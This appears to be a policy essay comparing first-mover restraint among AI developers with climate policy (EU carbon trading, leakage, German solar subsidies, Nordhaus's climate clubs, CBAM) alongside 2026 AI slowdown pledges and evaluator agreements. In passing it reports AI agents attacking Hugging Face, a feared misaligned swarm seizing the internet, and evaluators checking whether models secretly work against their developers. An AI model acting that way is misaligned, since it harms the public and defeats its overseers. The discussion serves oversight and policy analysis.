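Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also warn that the excuse may fail in court. If a worker inhaled asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two was enough to make him ill, each mine's owner could argue that he would have fallen ill without the exposure there. Some courts would still hold all five owners liable.

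Vague wording makes the problem worse. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision. OpenAI's conditions are fairly demanding by comparison, but its own staff decide whether it has met them.

### Nine hours in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei made an offer that tested how far rivals would reciprocate. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He feared that a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach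 researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps, and only the first was unconditional. In the first, Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, with desks, badges and company laptops, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during training. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law stood in the way. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

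Amodei thus offered inspection without asking for anything in return, but made slower development depend on what others did. He also limited how far democracies should slow, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if the delay exceeded the democracies' lead over China. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes how he ranked possible international agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as biological weapons, tests before release, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a full pause. This resembles Osgood's advice to start small. But according to The Indian Express, Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and argued that a wider American lead would create more room to negotiate limits later. Chinese officials could reasonably see that as an attempt to win the AI race before negotiating limits.

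The replies came the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. He called the evaluators a great idea and promised that "we will do the same" (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development*, 2026). At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct, though "the details need working through".

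Of the three replies, only Altman's matched a specific step. Musk and Hassabis approved but made no promise that anyone could check. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release does little about models that escape or misbehave inside the company that built them.

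OpenAI had its own reasons for Altman's promise, besides Amodei's example. Its agents had caused the worst incident of the summer, and Altman said pacing had been a main topic inside the company for weeks. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire public warning. Midterm elections were 51 days away, and Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. As with the nuclear cuts of 1991, the first step probably affected the timing and form of the rival's response more than its willingness to respond.

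### The White House Accord

On September 29, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four things each company agreed to have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking other systems;
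2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees all this.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing.

The accord is close in form to the uniform commitment that Schmidt and Ockenfels tested. The companies made the same promise at the same time, and none made it conditional on the others. They agreed to it whether or not the law required it, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But they didn't settle on a number or a standard that would make their promises comparable. The accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.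 The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which left the hardest part of the negotiation for later.

The accord extended a weaker version of Amodei's first step to more companies. On September 12, Google, Meta and xAI had not promised evaluators with employee-level access, but on September 29 they at least promised outside evaluators. The accord did not advance his second step. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

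### What the evaluators got

Anthropic began carrying out its promise 33 days after making it. On October 15 it announced that six employees of METR had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them.

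Those terms apply only to the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic apparently made concessions in the negotiations, but both companies still choose their own evaluators. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that such audits remain "company-controlled" until companies settle and publish the details.

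OpenAI took 65 days, signing agreements on November 16 with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can use some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers.

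In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, while Amodei had described Anthropic's arrangement as permanent. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI calls this a first phase and expects longer-term arrangements, so it may still keep the whole promise.

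Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord requires only an independent evaluator, which is much easier to provide than an evaluator with an employee's access. If OpenAI now measures itself against the accord, the joint promise has let it retreat from a stronger individual one. Joint commitments carry this risk when they don't explicitly preserve what the parties have already promised.

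### The pace itself

No company promised in September to slow its AI development by a definite amount, so rivals had no definite commitment to match. Amodei left the limits to be set through future coordination. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that he called for a slowdown while METR was still gathering the evidence that Anthropic's own progress had roughly doubled in speed. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

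Anthropic hadn't broken its word, because it had promised evaluators, not a slowdown. OpenAI announced no delay to match Anthropic's in November, and its September pause followed an accident. The exchange that began on September 12 had therefore produced outside inspection at two companies and a joint promise of audits at several more, but no reciprocal slowdown.

Part of the difficulty is that the leaders described pacing in terms a rival cannot measure. Altman wrote that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and he accepted that safety measures have significant costs. Amodei likewise expected progress to keep seeming fast. A company that doubled its speed when it could have tripled it could truthfully say it was pacing itself, but its competitors would see only that it was going twice as fast.

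## What first movers in climate policy paid and achieved

AI companies have only a few months' experience of holding back alone, but governments have more than two decades of it in climate policy. The European Union has charged power stations and heavy industry for their carbon dioxide since 2005, when most of its trading partners charged nothing. Under its *Emissions Trading System* (ETS), a company must hold a permit for every tonne it emits. The EU limits the number of permits, and a factory that cuts its emissions cheaply can sell the ones it no longer needs.

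Going first seems to have cost European companies little in the early years. In *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system on carbon emissions and economic performance* (2023), Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans compared regulated companies with similar unregulated ones. They found that the trading system cut emissions by about 10 percent between 2005 and 2012 without hurting the regulated companies' economic performance. The effect on global emissions also depends on what happened outside Europe.

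### How emissions leak

*Carbon leakage* is the rise in emissions elsewhere that a climate policy causes. It is the climate version of the replacement fraction, and it happens in two main ways. A steelmaker that has to pay for carbon may lose customers to foreign mills or build its next plant abroad. And when Europe burns less coal and gas, world fuel prices fall slightly, so people elsewhere burn more. New technology reduces leakage, and can even make it negative, if other countries copy Europe's cleaner methods.

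Economists express leakage as a percentage of the original cut, counted in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Suppose foreign mills replace 30 percent of the steel production that Europe gives up, and emit twice as much per tonne of steel as European mills. Leakage is then 60 percent. The cut still lowers world emissions, as any cut does if leakage is below 100 percent.

The newest review of the evidence, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), compares 25 modelling studies. Leakage forecasts in these studies range from −8 to 90 percent and average 27 percent. Forecast leakage is lower when more countries take part, by about 4.7 percentage points for every extra 10 percent of global emissions a scheme covers. In one model, leakage through industry drops from 28 to 3 percent if China joins Europe's effort. The level of the carbon price makes little difference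 to the forecasts.

Studies of what companies actually did after carbon pricing began give a more mixed picture:

| Where leakage might appear | What researchers measured |
|---|---|
| International trade in goods | No clear effect overall, though one study found a small one in Europe |
| Emissions shifted between a company's own sites | No clear effect in Europe, but some in China's pilot schemes |
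| Investment | A clear shift towards places without carbon pricing, in both Europe and China |
| Electricity from neighbouring US states | Slightly more coal power, and a larger but very uncertain rise in other generation, mainly gas |

The investment result is the most worrying because a new factory may run for decades, but it doesn't show that Europe's cuts were futile. *Environmental policy and investment location* (D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2025) examines how a country's carbon price affects where companies build capacity. According to Chen and colleagues, an earlier version found that heavy polluters were the most likely to invest elsewhere, but that overall leakage was small.

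### Why forecasts and measurements differ

Part of the difference comes from the methods. Empirical studies mostly compare regulated companies with unregulated ones. A fall in the world price of coal affects both groups, so the comparison misses its effect, which a model can include. But many models don't allow capital to move between countries, so they leave out the investment shift that researchers later observed.

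Free permits also make the measurements hard to interpret. Most of the European studies cover the years up to 2020, when the EU gave many free permits to industries that might move abroad. Suppose a steel plant emits 100,000 tonnes a year, permits cost €80 a tonne, and the plant gets 90,000 of them free. It pays €0.8 million a year instead of €8 million. Moving abroad would save it only that €0.8 million, because it would lose the free permits. It still has a reason to cut emissions, because it can sell unused permits for €80 each.

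Low leakage in those years could therefore mean that carbon pricing drives away little industry, or that free permits kept industry from leaving. The low carbon price, below €10 for much of the 2010s, could also explain it. But in China's pilot schemes, companies shifted investment elsewhere within about three years, even though the price averaged only $5 a tonne. In a VoxEU summary of their newer European research, Böning and colleagues wrote that leakage from regulated industries appeared "less negligible than previously identified".

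None of the quantitative studies in the review covers the spread of new technology, probably because it takes so long. That omission could matter a great deal, because the strongest case for going first in climate policy is about technology.

### Germany's solar panels

In 2000, Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act required grid companies to connect anyone's solar panels and buy the electricity at a fixed price for 20 years. From 2004, the price for a small rooftop system was 57.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, about three times what households paid for electricity. A family whose panels produced 4,500 kilowatt-hours a year would receive nearly €2,600 annually. Systems installed in each later year received a lower rate, so manufacturers had to keep cutting prices to sell panels.

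Electricity customers paid for solar and other renewable energy through a surcharge on their bills. The surcharge rose from about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to a peak of nearly 6.9 cents in 2017. A household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours that year paid about €240 before sales tax, somewhat less than half of it for solar. Energy-intensive companies paid a much lower rate, which raised the bill for everyone else. In 2022 the government abolished the surcharge and moved the cost to the federal budget.

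Solar modules cost about $5 per watt in 2000, less than $1 by the end of 2012 and roughly 20 cents by 2020. A common rule of thumb is that the price falls by about 20 percent each time the world's installed capacity doubles. By the end of 2012 the world had about 100 gigawatts of solar capacity, a third of it in Germany. If we simply subtract Germany's third, the rule implies that modules would have cost only about 14 percent more.

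That figure is probably too low, because it assumes that other countries would have installed just as many panels at the higher price. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) attributes about 60 percent of the fall in costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that created markets, which sets an upper limit on Germany's share. Some of that 60 percent was due to Japan, which subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, and later to Spain, Italy and others. Much of the remaining 40 percent came from publicly funded research. Germany's contribution was therefore substantial, but nobody can put an exact percentage on it.

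The commercial gains went largely to China. Suntech, founded there in 2001, grew by exporting panels to Germany and other subsidised markets. Chinese manufacturers bought much of their early machinery from German and other Western suppliers, and cheap loans helped them build enormous factories. Germany's Q-Cells, the world's largest maker of solar cells in 2008, filed for insolvency in 2012. By 2021, according to the International Energy Agency, China had more than 80 percent of the world's capacity at every main stage of solar panel production. Falling prices hurt Chinese companies too, and Suntech's main subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013.

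Germany's solar subsidies look much better as climate policy than as industrial policy. They were a disappointment for German panel makers, although installers, machinery suppliers and people with panels on their roofs did well. Cheaper panels for the rest of the world did far more for the climate than the German solar electricity itself, because Germany produces only about 2 percent of the world's emissions. Todd Gerarden's *Demanding Innovation* (2023) found a similar effect for consumer subsidies in general. A subsidy in one country leads international manufacturers to innovate, which increases the use of solar power in other countries.

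A country that waited until 2015 bought much better solar panels for a fraction of what Germany had paid, but prices would have fallen more slowly if every country had waited. In *Catalytic cooperation*, Hale (2018) argues that where early action makes later action cheaper, the main difficulty is getting anyone to start, and free-riding matters less than economists usually assume.

### Who had to cut under Kyoto and Paris

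The 1997 Kyoto Protocol divided the burden by negotiation. High-income countries agreed to limit their 2008–2012 emissions to 5 percent below 1990 levels, according to *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* in Issues in Science and Technology. The EU had to cut by 8 percent, the United States by 7 and Japan by 6, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level and Australia could emit 8 percent more. The EU then divided its target among its members. Germany accepted a 21 percent cut, which was easier to meet because much of East German industry had collapsed after 1990, and Portugal could increase its emissions by 27 percent.

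The US Senate voted 95–0 in July 1997 against any treaty that set limits for rich countries without new commitments from developing ones, and President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. Other governments went ahead, but the protocol could take effect only if industrialised countries with at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions ratified it. The United States accounted for 36 percent, so nearly all the others had to join. This gave Russia great bargaining power, and it ratified in 2004 after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

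The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005 but later lost support. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, withdrew in 2011 and complained that the treaty didn't cover the United States and China. Japan and Russia refused targets for a second period. In 2007 the EU promised to cut emissions by 20 percent by 2020 whatever others did, and by 30 percent if other rich countries made comparable cuts. It never raised its formal target to 30 percent.

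Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own pledge, and no formula divides the total effort among them. *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) argues that the voluntary design of both treaties encourages free-riding. But no other country followed when President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. In September 2020, weeks before the withdrawal took effect, China promised to become carbon neutral before 2060. The United States rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

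Other governments stayed in the Paris Agreement after the United States announced in 2017 that it would withdraw, which suggests that an agreement can survive the loss of one large member. But staying required little of them, since nobody can force them to meet their pledges. They might have pledged more if the United States had stayed.

### Nordhaus's club

Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, point out that even China and the United States together produce only about a third of the world's net emissions. No small group of countries can solve the problem alone. The economist William Nordhaus therefore looked for a way to make it worthwhile for countries to join the effort.

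Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculates the carbon price a country would set if it counted only the damage to itself. If damage is proportional to output, a country with 10 percent of the world's output suffers 10 percent of the damage from each tonne it emits, so it would set its price at a tenth of the global damage. With countries of their actual sizes, the average price would be about 12 percent of the best price for the world as a whole, or about $3 if a tonne does $25 of damage worldwide.

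In Nordhaus's proposed club, members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The table shows what the United States would gain or lose each year, in billions of 2011 dollars, if the carbon price were $25 a tonne and the other high-income countries had already joined.

| | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
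| 4 percent tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States would spend $11.9 billion on emission cuts if it joined and avoid $10.7 billion of damage. If it stayed out, it could free-ride, spending $0.3 billion and avoiding $7.3 billion of damage, mostly because of other countries' cuts. The tariff would cost the United States $15.6 billion as a non-member, but as a member it would gain $36.7 billion by taxing imports from the countries still outside.

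Most of the $44.1 billion difference between joining and staying out therefore comes from taxing outsiders, and that gain disappears as they join. Without the tax gain, the United States in this example would lose $1.2 billion as a member and $8.6 billion as an outsider, so it would still prefer membership, but by $7.4 billion.

Nordhaus simulated whether 15 regions would join a climate club. With no tariff on nonmembers, no region joined, and a club that began with Kyoto's original members fell apart. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 2 percent or more was enough for full participation, and at $50, a tariff of 5 percent achieved over 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not achieve full participation. The most ambitious clubs are the hardest to hold together because a higher carbon price makes membership more expensive, while the penalty for staying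 out remains the same.

These results depend on the assumption that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus wanted to change trade law to forbid retaliation, and warned that his scheme could endanger the open trading system. The burden would also fall unevenly. South Africa, whose economy depends heavily on coal, joined in only 45 percent of the simulated clubs with tariffs, compared with 88 percent for Canada.

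### Europe's border charge in 2026

The EU's more modest Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) has applied to imports of iron and steel, cement, fertilisers, aluminium, electricity and hydrogen since January 1, 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports*). Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods. The price follows the EU's own permit auctions and was €82.32 a tonne for the third quarter of 2026 (SteelOrbis, *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026*).

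If a tonne of imported steel caused two tonnes of emissions, the full charge at that price would be about €165. Importers pay less for now, because the EU reduces the charge to reflect the free permits its own producers still get. They can also deduct a carbon price already paid abroad. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that detailed rules issued in November explicitly recognise Turkey's trading system. A foreign government that introduces a carbon price can keep money that would otherwise go to Europe, which gives it a mild incentive to copy the first mover.

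The charge is also lower for cleaner producers. Fastmarkets' *European Commission publishes first CBAM certificate price* put the first-quarter charge on one common type of steel at about €101 a tonne from Turkey and €254 from India. These figures use the EU's default emissions estimates, and a producer that could prove its actual emissions would probably pay much less.

No importer has yet paid under the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), and certificates go on sale in February 2027. Importers must hand in their certificates for 2026 by September 30, 2027, or owe €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation, according to Mondaq. A 50-tonne threshold for goods exempts 90 percent of importers but keeps 99 percent of the emissions from iron, steel, aluminium and cement imports covered (European Parliament's *CBAM*).

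On December 1, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) to 417 more products, made largely of steel or aluminium, starting in 2028. Without the extension, a foreign company could avoid the charge by turning its steel into simple parts before shipping it. The change would raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion, according to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*.

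CBAM charges only for the carbon in particular goods, whereas members of Nordhaus's club would put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from a non-member. Nordhaus thought carbon charges like CBAM would persuade few countries to act, since most emissions come from things they don't export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity. CBAM can protect European steelmakers inside Europe, but it doesn't help them sell abroad and can't stop fuel prices from falling.

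The EU meant the charge to replace free permits, but it is now giving out more of them. In July the European Commission proposed letting companies that invest in cleaner production receive free permits until 2038 instead of 2034 (CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry*). In November negotiators agreed on a "safety cushion" of about 121 million free permits for the years to 2030 (The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*). At the third-quarter price, those permits are worth about €10 billion.

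### Does free-riding explain climate policy?

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that researchers have wrongly focused on free-riding, and that the main conflict over climate policy is domestic, between those who would gain from it and those who would pay for it. If fear of free-riders shaped climate policy, they reason, governments would match one another's efforts and do little without a treaty to restrain free-riders. They find weak evidence for either pattern. Governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what others did, with or without such a treaty.

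Domestic politics can change a country's climate policy regardless of what other countries do. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014 after a change of government, although other countries' policies had barely changed. In survey experiments published in 2014, Tingley and Tomz also found that most people's support for cutting emissions did not depend on whether other countries cut theirs.

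In *Comment*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reply that standard models of free-riding predict neither matching nor inaction, so the evidence can't count against those models. In Nordhaus's model, a selfish country sets its carbon price at its own share of the damage, which is low but above zero, whatever others choose. In Hoel's model, a country cuts less when others cut more. A government that acts alone and ignores its neighbours could therefore still be free-riding, by doing much less than would be best for everyone.

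How much a country does is a better test of self-interest than whether it acts at all. The EU produces about a sixth of the world's output, so by Nordhaus's rule a selfish EU would charge €82 a tonne only if each tonne did nearly €500 of damage worldwide. Most estimates are far lower, including the US Environmental Protection Agency's central figure of about $190 in 2023. Europe seems to be doing more than self-interest would justify, at least in the industries that pay the full price, and domestic politics could explain why.

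But the two explanations overlap. Italy and Poland pressed for the concessions in the July proposal, while Spain and the Scandinavian countries defended the existing system. That was a dispute within Europe over who should pay, as Aklin and Mildenberger would expect. Yet heavy industry's main argument for free permits is that its foreign competitors don't pay for carbon, and that argument would be much weaker if they did.

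## Where the climate comparison holds for AI companies and where it fails

AI companies complain that their competitors won't slow down, much as European steelmakers complain that their foreign competitors don't pay for carbon. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner who started reading about AI safety in 2026 describes how familiar the arguments seemed. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) is much less hopeful about the comparison. It argues that overfishing and global warming begin as prisoner's dilemmas but become assurance games as the damage grows and everyone can see it, whereas a race to powerful AI may be over before that happens.

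### Shared benefits, old debts and outsiders

Climate and AI share the same basic free-rider problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a state that makes only its own AI systems safe may weaken its AI industry and still face the same hazards from abroad. Europe took a similar risk with its heavy industry when it launched its emissions trading system in 2005. Few actors will go first on these terms, so the one that does is likely to care about more than its own interests.

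Delay has different consequences for AI than for fossil fuels, though. *Notes* remarks that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. They did heat homes and power hospitals, but a country can often get the same heat and power from a cleaner source. If an AI model arrives late, so do its benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A slowdown could therefore harm patients, which is a reason for a first mover to hold back only its most dangerous work and carry on with the rest.

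Disputes over past contribution apply to AI in part. India has long argued that rich countries caused most of the warming and should cut first. A Chinese negotiator could make a similar argument about AI, because American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. But old training runs do less harm today than old carbon dioxide, so America's record is a better reason to charge its companies for a safety programme than to make them wait.

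The comparison holds well for outsiders who bear risk without a say. Low-lying island states emit almost nothing and could lose much of their land. But those states have seats at the UN climate talks, while only Trump and six company executives signed September's White House Accord. Outsiders may also want different first steps than developers do. *Notes* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of people worried about job losses and only 27 percent about rogue AI, the least common concern. A slowdown could also hurt outsiders, since Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market now depends on optimism about AI. Their claim to protection falls most strongly on whichever developer can remove the most danger, even if it isn't the richest or the most advanced.

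### Safety methods and solar panels

Germany's expensive early solar panels made later ones cheaper for everyone. Amodei hopes for something similar from safety research, because other companies can adopt a method once somebody has published it.

The research itself seems to be getting cheaper. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

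Solar panels are an imperfect comparison because people buy them to save money on electricity. A safety method is often more like a filter on a factory chimney, which costs the owner money and mainly helps the neighbours. Rivals will readily copy it only if it is very cheap or also improves their products. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. That success probably explains why the method spread so quickly, but it also sped up the race between AI companies.

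*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer, as another precedent. The treaty worked under favourable conditions: scientists agreed about the danger, industry had substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and poorer countries received money and technology. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a dangerous model. But they can still share methods cheaply, and the leading developer is best placed to start because some problems appear only in the most capable models.

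### One failure may be enough

Warming depends on everyone's total emissions, so no single power station can wreck the climate. *Notes* expresses regret that campaigners made 1.5°C sound like a cliff edge when the science pointed to many thresholds at different temperatures. In AI, one developer's accident might be enough to cause a disaster. Amodei thinks the kind of swarm he fears could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and he wants every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

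If a country burns less coal this year and nobody else burns more, the atmosphere will contain less carbon dioxide for centuries. But a developer that postpones a dangerous training run from November to January may only delay an accident by two months. The delay helps only if someone uses the time to make the run safer or to prepare for an accident. A developer that goes first therefore needs a plan for using that time, whereas a country cutting emissions does not.

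The contrast is only partial, because parts of the climate may change abruptly and ordinary misuse of AI, such as fraud, adds up gradually. For such misuse, a developer's restraint works much more like a cut in emissions, and even a small reduction in harm is worth having.

### Losing one's place

Germany remained Europe's largest economy while it paid for solar power. A government can raise taxes to cover the cost of a climate policy, and its citizens don't emigrate because electricity prices rise. An AI developer has to keep attracting customers, researchers and investors, all of whom can leave within months.

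Homeland Security Newswire argues that scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves, as biologists did at the 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA research, but that commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The example also supports caution. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months, and Boeing lost far more by hurrying than a slower design would have cost.

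It is less clear that a developer would lose its place for good. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for roughly a year after March 2023, but the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. A company that gives up first place would probably have lost it soon anyway, and several companies have fallen behind and come back. The fear of permanent loss is more reasonable if AI soon begins to design its own successors, because a small lead might then grow. For now, a leading developer can withstand short delays, and the case for making it bear a long one alone is weak.

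### How quickly rivals copy

A steel mill takes years to build, so production moves abroad slowly. AI capabilities spread much faster, as these estimates of how far various models trail the leaders show:

| Followers | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones in hacking | 6 to 7 months |

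All three come from Epoch AI, the second from its May 2026 comparison and the third from *Open-weight models*. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can train for tests they can see. If so, the shorter figures exaggerate how fast followers catch up.

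These lags limit how long one company can keep a dangerous ability from spreading, but even a few months can matter a lot. In the first weeks of its restricted release, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws, giving the software's owners a chance to fix them before attackers had similar tools. Epoch AI reported that by October the Chinese model GLM 5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

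Because rivals copy quickly, a leading AI developer also has more influence over the shared risk than a single country has over the climate. Europe's cuts make coal slightly cheaper for everyone else, but a leading developer that releases less gives its followers less to copy. Nobody knows how much of the followers' progress depends on copying, and that share might fall as they improve. Still, the chance of slowing them is a reason for the leader to go first, and to hold back the release of a dangerous model as well as slow its training.

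### What outsiders can measure

Governments can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it buys and burns. Methane leaks and forest losses are harder to measure, but no country could run a hundred coal power stations in secret.

AI training is easier to hide than carbon emissions. Testing the models a company sells won't reveal the ones it keeps for itself, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that such tests would miss large private uses, including cyberattacks and unsafe research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade inspectors. Even with access, inspectors may not understand what they see. The Council on Foreign Relations worries that a system that keeps rewriting its own algorithms could become "mathematically illegible" to the people overseeing it.

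Developers can't hide everything, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists more than 20 ways to check on developers, including sensors attached to the chips, though most still need research. Anthropic points out that a credible pause needs rules for when it starts, when it ends and who decides. A country can start by cutting emissions and expect others to notice, but a developer would do better to start by letting inspectors in, because rivals may not believe in a slowdown they can't see.

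### A handful of developers

Two differences from climate change favour restraint in AI. First, far fewer actors matter. *Notes* counts a handful of frontier labs and a dozen or two states, compared with billions of emitters. Five developers could check on one another through ten two-way relationships, whereas the 195 or so governments in the climate talks would need almost 19,000.

The opposing view is that the number of AI developers is small only for now. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes AI development as faster-moving than climate policy, with more diverse actors and sharper competition. Researchers at GovAI, quoted in *Notes*, argue that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so society also needs to prepare for systems that get built anyway. Several executives at the White House meeting didn't sign September's accord, and neither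 did any Chinese company.

A small group is also more fragile in one respect. If each of five developers independently has an 80 percent chance of joining an agreement, the chance that all five join is only 33 percent. A climate agreement that leaves out a fifth of the world's emissions can still achieve most of its benefits, but one reckless developer at the frontier could undo the work of the other four.

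On balance, the small number of AI developers still seems an advantage, though it may not last. Developers have more reason than governments to seek an agreement early, while there are still few important parties. Competition law limits what companies may agree to without government help.

### Harm to the developer itself

The other difference is that a developer might be a victim of its own unsafe system, while a country suffers only a fraction of the damage from each tonne it emits. If a company lost control of a very powerful AI, its owners and staff would be in danger along with everyone else, so the company itself gets part of the benefit of caution.

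*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, turns this into a simple model in which two sides can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If either races, the winner loses control of its AI with probability *p*, which is a disaster for both. Otherwise, the winner gains what the loser loses. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

Let a win be worth 1, a loss −1, a disaster −9 and mutual restraint 0, and let *p* be the chance that racing leads to disaster. If B holds back, A expects (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or 1 − 10*p*, from racing. At a *p* of 5 percent that is 0.5, so A races, as in the prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent it is −1, so A would rather hold back too. If B races, A always does better by racing, since it might win. The two are therefore in an assurance game when *p* is above 10 percent. The general threshold is *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W*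 is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the disaster. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more.

Being in an assurance game doesn't mean that either side will stop. If the danger is 20 percent, A should stop only if it thinks B is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. At 12 percent, A needs to be about 81 percent sure. A developer with a weak expectation that its rival will follow can sensibly stop only if the danger is well above the threshold.

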